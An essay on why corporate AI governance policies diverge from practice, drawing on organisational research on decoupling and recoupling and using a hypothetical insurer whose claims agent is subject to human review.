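Researchers in this field often claim that companies that adopt a practice early want results, while those that adopt it later want approval. If this is true of AI policies, knowing when a company adopted its policy would help outsiders judge whether the company follows it.

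The claim owes much to a 1983 study by Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker of how American cities adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. The reform replaced political patronage with hiring by examination. Cities adopted it quickly where their state required it. Elsewhere it spread slowly, and at first characteristics such as a city's size and share of immigrants helped predict whether it would adopt the reform. In later years they no longer did. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters were solving their own problems, while later ones adopted the reform because it had come to be seen as the proper way to run a city.

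Tolbert and Zucker inferred these motives from a change in what predicted adoption, but the same pattern could have other causes. For example, if the cities with the greatest need adopted first, the remaining cities would be more alike, and their characteristics would predict adoption less well. Tolbert and Zucker also studied formal adoption, not whether officials stopped hiring their friends.

Later research on civil service reform suggests more varied motives. Ruhil (2003), in *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, analysed 252 cities between 1900 and 1940 and found that city size, the share of foreign-born residents, local election rules and state law still helped to determine when and where reform occurred. Their influence may have weakened over the period, but it doesn't suggest that cities were merely copying. Anzia and Trounstine (2024), in *Civil Service Adoption in America*,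 collected data on more than 1,000 municipal governments and argue that organised city employees, such as firefighters, made adoption more likely. Some councils may therefore have adopted reform because of pressure from employees rather than to gain efficiency or a modern image.

The evidence from hospitals is somewhat better, because researchers looked at what adopters did as well as when they adopted. In *Customization or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) used surveys and archival records to study total quality management in more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters adapted the method to their own needs to gain efficiency, while later adopters tended to take the standard version and gained legitimacy from it.

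Even so, adopting a standard version does not prove that an organisation wanted only legitimacy. A small hospital might sensibly copy a method that others have already tested, just as a small insurer might do better with ISO/IEC 42001 than with rules of its own. The evidence against the late adopters is that the study linked conformity with legitimacy and customisation with efficiency.

The most direct evidence comes from executive incentive plans, because researchers could compare adoption with use. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, found that 54% of the plans they studied led to no grants of shares. Early adopters were more likely to put their plans into effect, while later ones may have been seeking approval. Unused plans were also especially common at companies with powerful chief executives or poor past performance.

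The date a company adopts a policy is therefore weak evidence of its motive, which is itself a poor predictor of results. A federal law, the Pendleton Act, imposed civil service reform on American post offices. Aneja and Xu (2023) studied the law's gradual introduction in more than 2,300 cities between 1875 and 1905 and found that it reduced delivery errors and raised productivity. The gains were largest in election years, when the reform kept experienced staff in their jobs. Research published by the Cato Institute, however, found that the law had a limited effect on cost-effectiveness even over 20 years. Still, the postal results show that an organisation can benefit from a rule it adopted only because it had to.

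Adoption dates are also misleading for AI because companies begin to need controls at different times. An insurer that buys its first agent in 2028 and writes a policy the same month would count as a late adopter, even though it acted promptly once it needed a policy. A company that published AI principles in 2019 and gave an agent access to its payment system in 2026 would count as an early adopter, but it may have had no relevant controls in between. It would be more useful to know how long a company used a system before putting a control in place, and whether it adapted the control to that system.

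### When companies define what the law requires

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, gave a reason to doubt that legal duties leave less room for empty policies than fashion or imitation does. She set it out most fully in her 2016 book *Working Law*. Her main example is the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned employment discrimination but did not spell out what employers had to do to comply.

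Employers responded with visible structures, such as anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and internal complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these structures to one another as legal requirements. Judges then began to accept them as evidence that an employer treated people fairly, often without examining whether they worked, so the companies subject to the law in effect determined much of what it meant. Edelman and her colleagues read federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to these structures more over time.

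A structure can satisfy a court without changing the work. Westphal and Zajac mention a small liberal arts college that Edelman and her colleagues studied, where the affirmative action officer issued policy statements that met the legal requirements but preserved discretion over hiring and promotion.

The EU AI Act leaves some requirements open to this kind of reinterpretation. For example, companies will have to decide what makes someone competent to oversee a high-risk system. If most of them settle on a one-hour online course and a sentence in the job description, consultants would recommend the course because most companies use it, and a court might eventually accept it as the normal standard of care. The duty to keep logs for at least six months is harder to reinterpret, because an inspector can check how long the logs were kept.

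Nobody can say whether this will happen, because the duties don't apply yet. Edelman's evidence also comes from American judges, who mostly encountered a company's procedures in lawsuits about one employee's treatment. Deployers are due to report serious incidents to European authorities, who may therefore be better able to learn whether a control failed.

### Both kinds of decoupling in responsible AI

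*Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Horneber, 2025) reviews earlier research to explain why many organisations struggle to put responsible AI into practice even though many frameworks, methods and tools are available. Horneber concludes that policy–practice decoupling and means–ends decoupling can both explain this difficulty.

The two problems need different remedies. If the insurer's supervisor has set the software to confirm denials automatically, the insurer has to switch that setting off and clear the backlog some other way. If handlers open every case but see only the agent's summary, enforcing the review rule more strictly will not help, because they are already following it.

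Horneber sees AI practitioners, the people who build, manage or oversee these systems, as key to implementing responsible AI. They can drive it or hold it back, depending on whether they act as institutional entrepreneurs, who try to change how their organisation works, or as custodians, who protect existing arrangements.

Because the article is a review, it can show that decoupling fits the difficulties other researchers have reported, but not how common decoupling is. Some of the same cases could also be explained by delay. A company that approved a policy in March and has not trained its staff by June may just be slow. The two explanations become easier to distinguish over time, because a slow company should have a budget, a person in charge and less unfinished work each quarter, while one that has decoupled its policy may have none of these after two years and see no problem.

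### What this predicts for AI controls

If this account is right, companies will keep their AI policies for a long time, and those policies will be more alike from company to company than the work is. The gap between policy and work should be widest where a control slows the work down and outsiders cannot see whether anyone applies it. Human review of an agent's decisions meets both conditions. Companies should also be reluctant to collect figures that would expose the gap, such as how often reviewers overrule the agent or how long they spend on each case.

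That last prediction is useful because it distinguishes decoupling from lack of skill. An insurer that doesn't know how to design a good review should welcome data on its handlers' decisions, while one that relies on the logic of confidence should find reasons not to collect it. IMDA already recommends tracking overrides and response times, so a company that follows the rest of IMDA's guide but omits this tracking would be a suspected case of decoupling.

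AI also makes the gap between policy and practice easier to detect than it was in Meyer and Rowan's schools. An observer had to sit in a classroom to find out what a teacher did, but an agent and the software around it can record every proposal, approval and payment. Anyone with access to the log could find the automatic confirmations in an afternoon. But someone has to want to check, and Meyer and Rowan would expect many boards and agencies not to ask.

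The account fits technical limits less well than it fits policies. A review can lapse because the handlers are busy, but a payment limit already in the system stays there until someone removes it. The insurer could still grant so many exceptions that the limit has little effect.

### What a paper policy lets insiders do

Even a policy that nobody follows can have an effect, because anyone in the company can quote it, and the account goes too far if it denies this. If an insurer has no policy, a supervisor can treat a claims handler's objection to automatic confirmation as one opinion among several. If a policy requires human review, the handler can point out that the supervisor is breaking a company rule. The legal department may also support her, because it will not want to explain in court why the insurer ignored its own rule.

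When a policy that was only formal comes to govern the work, researchers call the process recoupling. Meyer and Rowan leave room for this. They write that people who publicly commit themselves to an organisation's structures also commit to making things work behind the scenes, and they take no position on whether decoupled organisations, whose formal structures are separate from their work, are less effective overall. Horneber's institutional entrepreneurs might use a formal policy to change the work in this way.

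The history of the civil service suggests that people with a personal interest in a rule are likely to make the effort to see it followed. City firefighters, for example, had a strong interest in rules that protected them from political dismissal. Customers with wrongly denied claims have an interest in human review, but they are outside the company and may not know that the rule exists. Claims handlers know about it and also stand to benefit, because an insurer that takes review seriously needs to employ more of them.

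A policy does little to help these people if nobody above the supervisor will listen. In the buyback study, companies carried out more of their plans when the board had more power relative to the chief executive. A handler who can complain to an independent risk committee is in a much better position than one who must go through the supervisor who changed the setting.

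## The case that controls are carried out but do not reduce harm

Suppose the claims handler's complaint succeeds, and the insurer switches off the automatic confirmation and orders its staff to open every denial the agent proposes. Staff now follow the policy, but if they spend twenty seconds on each review, all ten wrong denials still go out. This is means–ends decoupling, and some sociologists think it becomes more likely as outsiders check more closely whether organisations follow their own rules.

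### What closer scrutiny changes

Almost thirty years after co-writing *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Walter Powell returned to the subject with Patricia Bromley in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012). They argue that researchers had concentrated on the gap between policy and practice and overlooked a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends. Organisations had come under growing pressure to be transparent and to follow their own policies, in areas ranging from the environment to employee morale, which makes it harder to sustain a policy that nobody carries out.

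But outsiders tend to scrutinize what they can observe. A regulator or a large customer can easily find out whether the insurer's handlers opened each case. To find out whether fewer customers were wrongly refused, they would have to decide the claims again. The insurer can therefore satisfy them by carrying out the review, whether or not the handlers catch any errors. If results were as easy to see, outsiders would ask for them, and a useless review would not last long. The gap between means and ends should be widest where nobody can easily trace the link between them.

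Bromley and Powell expect organisations in this position to grow more complex, keep reforming themselves and often divert resources from their main goals. The insurer might add a second reviewer and a dashboard showing that staff completed 100% of reviews. Neither would show whether the reviews work, so the next manager could reasonably propose a different scheme. Each scheme would leave the handlers less time to look at photographs of broken phones.

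Corporate social responsibility raises the same problem. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that researchers need to move from asking whether companies implement such activities to how the activities affect the environment and society. Its title implies that companies can limit the gap between implementing activities and achieving their intended effects.

### Audits that check the control system

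An audit may not show whether controls reduce harm. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits tend to check an organisation's system of control and not the activity the system is supposed to control. Auditors cannot repeat all the work of a hospital or a bank, so they check that it has procedures and that its records show people following them. Organisations respond by producing the records that auditors need, and having those records can gradually become the working definition of good performance.

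An auditor visiting the insurer would find a written review policy, a named owner and a log showing a human review for every denial. Even an auditor with no reason to be lenient could pass this control without opening a claim. ISO/IEC 42001 seems to have the same weakness, because it is a standard for management systems, and a company can manage its use of AI in an orderly way and still refuse valid claims.

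Power's argument allows that checking a control system can be useful. An auditor who looked at the settings as well as the policy would catch the insurer that had set its software to confirm denials automatically. Checking is much less effective at detecting a review that takes place but fails.

### Diversity training and diversity committees

To find out how often this happens, researchers need separate data on what organisations did and what followed. Both kinds of data exist for diversity programmes in American companies. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, combined a survey of employers with the workforce figures that private employers file with the federal government each year. They followed 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and asked whether the share of women and black employees in management rose after an employer introduced each measure.

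They compared each workplace with itself over time. This rules out the explanation that employers who had always cared more about diversity also had more diverse managers. They also adjusted for changes common to all workplaces in a given year and for many other factors, such as lawsuits and the make-up of the local labour force. The table shows their estimates of how the odds that a manager came from each group changed with each measure.

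| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men | Workplaces using it in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% | 19% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% | 11% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% | 63% |
| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change | 39% |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% | 19% |

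These are changes in odds, so they look larger than the changes in shares. In a workplace where white women held 22% of management jobs, a 19% rise in the odds would raise their share to about 25%. For black women, who held 1.4% on average, a 27% rise in the odds would raise it to about 1.8%.

Training was twice as common as committees, although it had no clear benefit for any of the three groups. Most of this training was more than a formality, since it was mandatory in 70% of the workplaces that offered it to managers, and 98% of the programmes used live facilitators. Kalev and colleagues argue that when everyone shares responsibility for diversity but it is nobody's main job, managers attend the course and go back to their production targets, whereas a committee or a full-time officer keeps checking progress. Training and most of the other programmes also had better effects in workplaces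 that had made someone responsible for diversity.

The study was not an experiment, and an employer may set up a committee just when its leaders become serious about diversity. The committee's apparent effect would then come from the leaders' change of mind. Still, the result should make a company hesitate before relying on a course in responsible AI, and it is some evidence for committees, which are easy to dismiss as symbolic.

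### Chief risk officers who added risk

Assigning responsibility can also backfire, as Frank Dobbin found in a later study of banks with Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017). American regulators introduced new policies to control bank risk around the turn of the century, and many banks appointed chief risk officers. The study tried to explain why the same banks then bought far more of the new, untested financial derivatives, contracts whose value depends on that of other assets.

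Pernell and her colleagues examined the derivatives holdings of the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked when the study came out, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, such as credit derivatives, but no more likely to use older and safer ones. At JP Morgan, the assets underlying its credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008. This increase is weaker evidence than the comparison between banks, because it may reflect growth in the whole market.

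Pernell and her colleagues propose two explanations. Risk managers had lost influence during the calm and prosperous 1990s, and they regained it by presenting themselves as able to raise profits. By the time they became executives, many aimed to maximise returns for a given level of risk, and the new derivatives looked like a good way to do so. Appointing a senior risk manager may also have led other managers to relax because someone else seemed to be looking after risk, an effect called moral licensing.

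Banks may instead have hired risk officers because they already planned to trade more derivatives. The contrast with safer derivatives doesn't fully rule this out, since a bank would most need an expert for the complicated ones. Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but didn't get into nearly as much trouble, and Pernell wonders whether those officers had different aims or stricter bosses. Congress still favored the role after the crisis. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* (2019), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, notes that the Dodd-Frank Act requires a chief risk officer at publicly traded banks with at least $50 billion in assets.

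Differences between the officers' jobs help reconcile the diversity and banking studies. A diversity officer's job was to raise the number that Kalev and her colleagues measured, while many chief risk officers had come to see their job as earning more from risk. If the insurer pays a head of responsible AI according to how many agents she helps to launch, it may well get more agents and no fewer wrong denials. Moral licensing is harder to prevent through job design. A handler who knows that a responsible AI team approved the agent may feel less need to question it.

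### Phishing training that staff closed at once

The best test of a widespread safety control comes from computer security. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send simulated ones to their own staff, and anyone who clicks the link is taken to a training page. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this method among more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre.

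The trial ran for eight months in 2023 and used ten different emails. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of training after a click, either static or interactive, and either general or tailored to the email that had fooled them. The fifth saw only an error page. Because assignment was random, differences in later clicking are good evidence of the training's effect.

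Training helped only slightly. Averaged over the ten phishing emails, about 13.8% of untrained employees clicked, compared with 12.0% of trained ones. The choice of email mattered far more, since about 2% of staff fell for a message about an Outlook password and roughly 30% fell for one about vacation policy. An attacker may need only one click to get in, so cutting clicks from 138 to 120 per thousand emails may make a hospital hardly any safer.

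Ho and colleagues also found why the effect was so small. Employees left over half of the training sessions within ten seconds and completed only 24% of sessions. Those who completed interactive training had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received it but didn't finish. However, people who finish a security exercise may be more careful to begin with, so this doesn't show that forcing everyone to finish would work. The study also found no significant link between clicking and how recently an employee had taken the compulsory annual security course, though the timing of that course was not randomised.

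Employers can misread their own records of such programmes. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 staff at a large research university between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between employees, so it overstates any harm done by the training page shown after a click. After adjusting for those differences and for earlier behaviour, the study estimated that a click and its training page raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

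The page's design mattered. Pages that appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb, or that explicitly urged staff to report suspicious emails, largely removed the tendency to click again. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email slightly strengthened it. A control that does little in its usual form may therefore be worth redesigning before a company abandons it. However, this evidence is observational, and the San Diego trial found little difference between its four kinds of training.

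### Human review of AI output

Reviewing an agent's decisions is similar to working through a full inbox. In both tasks, a person must notice an occasional bad item among many that look normal, usually under pressure to get through them. Hydari and colleagues cite 2026 research by Lu and colleagues, which found that multitasking and a heavy load on working memory severely impair people's ability to detect phishing.

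Workload is the simplest reason for a review to fail. One handler spending twenty seconds on each of the insurer's 100 daily denials finishes in 33 minutes. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the same denials take almost 17 hours, which is more than two full-time handlers can do in a day. A manager who budgets for one handler therefore ensures that most of the reviews will be superficial, even if the policy requires proper ones.

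Rare errors are also harder to spot than common ones. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Reading an insurance claim is a different task, but the figures illustrate how rarity could affect the insurer's review.

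If ten of every 100 denials were wrong, handlers who missed 16% of the errors would catch about 8.4, or one for every 12 cases reviewed. If the vendor then improved the agent so that only one denial in 100 was wrong, and the handlers missed 30%, they would catch one error for every 143 cases. At ten minutes a case, the time needed to catch one error would rise from two hours to about 24. Customers would still be much better off, because wrong denials that got through would fall from 1.6 per 100 to 0.3. But less of their protection would come from the review, and a manager would have a defensible reason to give the handlers less time. If an update later made the agent worse, the insurer would be relying on handlers who had stopped looking for errors.

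Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with diagnostic advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, and all were free to ignore the advice. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small, and its errors were far more frequent than they would be in a system that a hospital had agreed to use, which should have made them easier to notice.

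Usage records show that people approve each step less often as they gain experience. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published data on Claude Code, its agent for writing software. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly a fifth of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than two fifths. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. So although the drop in approval looks like automation bias, they may have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in, which could be a better use of their attention. The figures don't measure how many errors either group caught.

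For the same reason, an approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is doing her job well. A handler who confirms 99 out of 100 denials may have overturned the only wrong one, or she may have missed nine of ten wrong ones.

### Executives who chose the wrong controls

Controls may also fail because the people who choose them don't know which control suits which risk. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives with some responsibility for AI at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. It asked them to identify the appropriate controls for five AI-related risks. On average, only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did no better, at 11%.

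The test measured whether executives picked the answers EY considered right. EY's announcement does not include the questions or the scoring method, so a wrong answer could be a useless control or merely a second-best one. The low score may partly reflect a demanding format, since someone guessing at random among four options, one of them correct, would score 25%. EY also sells advice on responsible AI, so it benefits when executives conclude they need help.

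Respondents to the same survey also reported that their companies had already implemented seven of nine responsible AI measures on average. If that figure and the test result are both roughly right, companies are carrying out many controls chosen by people who can't reliably say what those controls are for. However, senior executives rarely configure controls themselves, so the insurer's chief risk officer could fail EY's test while an engineer sets the payment limit correctly.

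### The governance inversion hypothesis

A more extreme version of this case holds that adding controls can leave a company less able to control its AI. In a June paper, *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) argues that growing regulation of complex AI systems may make governance more visible while weakening a company's real ability to change or stop those systems.

The paper describes four ways companies could carry out controls without reducing harm. They may spread authority over so many departments that nobody clearly has the power to decide. They may set up committees that attract attention but cannot block anything. They may depend on vendors both for the systems and for the tools meant to show compliance. And they may require so many approvals that action comes too late. For instance, the insurer's duty manager might have been able to halt the agent on her own in 2025.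 Two years later, she might need agreement from the legal department, the risk committee and the vendor while faulty payments keep going out.

This goes further than ordinary decoupling, in which a control only fails to help. Frimpong offers no data for this hypothesis, but presents six propositions for others to test, and doesn't expect the effect in every organisation.

The argument is more convincing about slow approval, a real danger that a company can test for by timing how long a stop takes. It is less convincing in linking dependence on vendors to regulation, since most companies buy AI because they can't build it and would do so without any rules. Rules also don't always disperse authority. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary authority, and American bank examiners want a named owner for each system. Frimpong advises companies to concentrate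 veto power and make ownership clear, which fits the finding that diversity programmes worked better when someone was responsible for them.

### Controls whose effects can be counted

The case depends on results being hard to see, but the results of some controls are easy to see. For example, the insurer's software enforces the payment limit without anyone having to stay alert. The insurer can test the limit by sending through a dummy claim for €1,400, first as one payment and then as three.

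The company can also estimate what the limit is worth. Suppose the system stops 40 payments above €500 in a month, and handlers find that six were wrong by an average of €900. The limit has saved €5,400, but it required 40 checks and delayed payments to 34 customers who were owed the money. A manager can use these figures to decide whether €500 is the right level, without having to trust a consultant, a certificate or her own impression that the agent is working properly.

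The limit cannot prevent a wrong denial or a wrong payment of €300. Companies that favour controls they can measure may protect themselves well against overpaying but poorly against treating customers unfairly. Preventing many of the harms that AI controls are meant to address requires someone to judge whether a decision was right, and for those harms the argument still largely holds.

However, results that are hard to see can be made easier to see. Kalev and her colleagues could tell which diversity measures worked because the government had required employers to count their managers every year. The San Diego researchers could do the same for phishing training because they knew which emails were fake and had left one group untrained. An insurer could have an experienced handler decide a random sample of denied claims again each month, without seeing the agent's or first reviewer's conclusions.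 This would take a few days of work, and the insurer could use the results to estimate how many wrong denials its reviewers let through.

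## The case that imitated controls become real

If the insurer has an experienced handler re-decide a sample of denied claims each month, she will soon know more about its mistakes than her managers do, and she may start asking them to fix the review. This could happen even if the insurer started sampling only because a competitor had.

A programme that a company copies for appearance still needs people to run it, published statements and software to produce its records. Any of these can push the company towards doing what its policy says, a process called recoupling. The evidence for this comes mostly from case studies of a government agency, banks, a school and corporate privacy departments, and from newer research on people who work on AI inside companies.

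### Specialists who believe in the policy

In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), the organisational researcher András Tilcsik described how recoupling happened at a government agency in a post-communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency adopted a formal budgeting system with rules for dividing money, but its senior officials, whose careers went back to the communist period, kept dividing it at their own discretion.

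But the agency needed calculations to make the system look real, so it hired people trained to produce them. These recruits believed in budgeting by rules. As they gained influence and the older officials lost it, the formal system began to determine who got the money.

Something similar could happen at the insurer. Suppose a large customer sends the insurer a long questionnaire about AI, and the insurer hires a governance manager to answer it. She asks for the log to check one answer and finds that the software has been confirming denials automatically. She now has to write something false, leave the answer blank or get the setting changed.

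Tilcsik's study covers a single agency, so it traces the steps but can't show how common they are. It shows that the rules came to govern the budget, but not that the agency spent its money better. Even after recoupling closes the gap between policy and practice, a control can still fail, as the insurer's twenty-second review does.

### Promises that critics can cite

Public statements may also change a company, even when it does not yet do what it says. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argue that gaps between words and action in corporate social responsibility (CSR) are not necessarily bad, because stating an ideal can prompt a company to improve. Their argument is theoretical and does not show how often talk leads to action.

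Haack, Schöneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, applied a similar idea to the Equator Principles. Under this voluntary 2003 standard, banks assess the social and environmental risks of large projects such as dams and pipelines before they lend. The study examined the stories through which banks and outside observers came to share an understanding of the standard. A bank may sign up mainly to improve its image, but campaigners can then quote its promise back at it. The bank can't reject the criticism without disowning the promise, so it may commit itself a little further each time it answers.

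Schoeneborn, Haack and Wickert (2011), in *Von rhetorischer zu organisationaler Realität?*, distinguish how widely a standard is adopted from how deeply each organisation adopts it, and find that the principles spread rapidly and widely through project finance. The principles' effect on lending is more disputed. The Law Gazette reports that the campaign group BankTrack has raised problems with them since 2003 and says that member banks still finance projects that harm local communities and the climate. BankTrack also objects to the wording of the revised principles, which in countries such as the United States and Canada require only that a consultant evaluate how a project consulted indigenous peoples, so a project can comply without their consent.

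The wording of an AI policy matters for the same reason. A customer who learns about the automatic confirmations can show that the insurer broke its word if it promised that "a person reviews every denial", but she would struggle to do so if it promised only to "use AI responsibly".

People who work in CSR tend to think promises help. Emerald Publishing describes Lisa Koep's interviews with CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, one of whom called public statements a "commitment device". Such people have an obvious reason to value their own work. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), another theoretical article, argues more cautiously that lofty talk first attracts scrutiny from employees, but that managers who just keep repeating it create tensions that lead employees to disengage. To avoid this, it argues, managers have to let people debate the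 ideal and the company's failure to meet it.

### Managers who begin to enforce the rule

A new manager may also take an old policy literally. The sociologist Tim Hallett saw this happen during a two-year ethnography of an urban elementary school, published as *The Myth Incarnate* (2010). The school had accepted accountability in principle while leaving teachers largely alone in their classrooms, much as Meyer and Rowan would have expected. Then a new principal began to monitor the teachers and hold them to standard procedures.

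The policy did come to govern the work, but the school fell into turmoil. Teachers no longer knew what to expect or what counted as good teaching, which Hallett calls epistemic distress, and they organised against the principal. In *Inhabited Institutionalism*, Cleckner and Hallett (2022) conclude more generally that recoupling can threaten an organisation's legitimacy if its members find the new practices ineffective or insincere.

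A claims manager who suddenly required ten-minute reviews could expect a similar reaction. The handlers would face a backlog, and colleagues who had promised customers quick decisions would want to know who was responsible. Such conflict may show that a rule has started to matter, since people have no reason to fight over a rule that everyone ignores. But people also fight over bad rules, so conflict over human review does not show that the review is worthwhile.

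Managers can also soften a rule while appearing to enforce it. Research by Duncan describes school principals who had to carry out state-required teacher evaluations. To reduce the stress on teachers, the principals often let them put on a "dog and pony show", a lesson that followed district policy but differed from their everyday teaching. The insurer's handlers could likewise review ten cases well while a manager watched, so data from an ordinary day would be better evidence.

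### Tools in the ordinary workflow

A rule built into software can stay in force after the manager who enforced it changes jobs. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reviews several earlier studies of specialists who built their controls into procedures and tools. Deng and colleagues found that AI ethics teams were "piggybacking" on established procedures, for example by adding a checklist to a product's existing privacy review. In another study, security staff built code-testing tools and hoped that engineers would adopt them because they were easy to use and helpful.

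The insurer could do this by putting the customer's photographs and the insurance policy on the same screen as the button that confirms a denial, so handlers would see the evidence without opening another program. After a year or two, they might find it odd to decide a claim without that evidence, and a new manager would have to make a deliberate effort to remove it from the screen.

A tool can also turn a mistake into routine practice. Ahlawat and colleagues cite research showing that practitioners sometimes adapt their systems to the metrics a fairness toolkit offers, even where those metrics don't apply.

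Large groups have a particular reason to prefer shared tools to shared principles. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports a case study by researchers at Stanford and the luxury group LVMH. They studied a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units. One charter applied to the whole group, and each unit had to work out how to comply. In 2024 the group was still developing its central compliance checks. The researchers found that units struggled to put principles into practice and that accountability for risk was inconsistent.

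This could be an early stage of recoupling. The company started the assessment itself, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted the charter only for show. The group had also helped develop more than half of the AI systems its units used, so it could have built some controls once and used them across many units. However, the assessment left out systems bought from vendors, and a company has fewer places to insert a control in software it did not write.

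### What happened with privacy officers

Corporate privacy is probably the closest precedent for AI governance, because companies made a new kind of specialist responsible for a technology that other departments wanted to use freely. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field had identified as leaders.

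These officers said their job went well beyond writing privacy notices. They advised on business decisions, tried to anticipate what customers would object to, and worked to make privacy part of how business units operated. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, privacy professionals also created new norms in their companies through internal audits and dedicated engineering teams.

Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of this to outside pressure. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could act against unfair or deceptive practices without first listing them, and state laws made companies disclose data breaches. Executives couldn't predict what would get them into trouble, so they needed someone who could make an informed guess. Edelman found that vague law let employers satisfy judges with empty structures, but in privacy it seems to have given the specialists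 some power, perhaps because a regulator that keeps changing its demands is harder to satisfy with a fixed procedure.

The legal scholar Ari Waldman is much more pessimistic. In a passage that Ahlawat and colleagues quote, he describes privacy workers as "so constrained by antiprivacy organizational structures" that they end up serving corporate surveillance. He says companies limit these workers' contact with product teams and produce extensive documentation instead of actually protecting privacy.

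Both accounts could be accurate about different companies, or about different parts of the same company. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed admired people in senior posts, who were likely to have more influence than most and had some reason to overstate it. Their interviews show that a privacy officer can become powerful but are poor evidence that the typical one did.

### AI ethics staff in technology companies

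Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States who were working on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. The interviewees included engineers, researchers, and product and project managers. The study dates from 2024, before companies gave agents as much freedom as they do now, but the obstacles it describes have little to do with what the models can do.

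Interviewees at first relied heavily on personal relationships, which work only while the same people stay in touch. They then made real progress in turning improvised efforts into routines. They formalised steps in the product release process, standardised documentation and built technical tools that other teams could reuse.

They had much less success in changing the products, because they had no authority over them and product teams had their own goals and deadlines. It was hard to interest anyone in a harm that had not happened yet, and progress depended on support from leaders. They were most persuasive when they presented ethics as preparation for regulation or as quality assurance. Concerns that fit neither argument tended to make no progress, which is why Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics".

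An AI governance manager at the insurer could easily argue for the payment limit on these terms, because overpaying is plainly a defect. She could probably also win support for reviewing denials if a law required it or complaints were rising. She would find it harder to argue that the agent should stop asking grieving customers for a fourth document if the requests are legal and save money.

### Product managers as guardrails

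In many software companies, ethics staff have to persuade a product manager, who sets a team's priorities and decides how it spends its time. Engineers and ethicists often describe product managers as gatekeepers. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) reports what product managers themselves said in 25 interviews and a survey of 303 people in several countries. All the interviewees used generative AI in their work or were building it into products, so the study covers some of the everyday use that concerns deployers.

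The product managers saw themselves as guardrails who uphold their leaders' standards, not as gatekeepers with independent authority. If engineers wait for the product manager to decide and she waits for her leaders, a known problem can stay unsolved without anyone choosing to ignore it. Smith and colleagues found that this diffused responsibility, and uncertainty about what responsible AI involves, held managers back.

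Managers could do some things without special support, such as protecting private data and reviewing outputs themselves or with their team. Audits, bias tests, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and launch delays needed backing from the organisation. Leadership commitment and organisational principles made some responsible practices up to fourteen times more likely.

The study used logistic regression, which normally gives odds ratios. If fourteen is an odds ratio, a practice that 10% of managers follow without support is one that about 61% would follow with it. This is still a very large difference, but it is the largest the study found, and the survey relied on managers' own reports. Managers who care about the subject may also seek out employers whose leaders do. Of the interviewees, 80% worked in the technology industry and only one in finance, so the insurer's head of claims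 may see her role differently.

Even so, the finding on principles counts against the view that they are mere decoration. Written principles seem to help someone who acts as a guardrail more than they would help a gatekeeper, because a guardrail sees her job as upholding the company's standards and can do that only if the company has some.

### When the process succeeds and when it fails

In each of the more successful cases, someone inside the organization wanted the policy to work and had enough power to act on it. Hallett's principal had that power from the start, Tilcsik's specialists acquired it over time, and the privacy officers got theirs from regulators. Smith and colleagues review earlier research that also found that recoupling typically requires either outside pressure or commitment from senior management. The policies were also specific enough that someone could notice a breach.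 Unlike a promise to be fair, a budget rule produces a result that officials either follow or don't.

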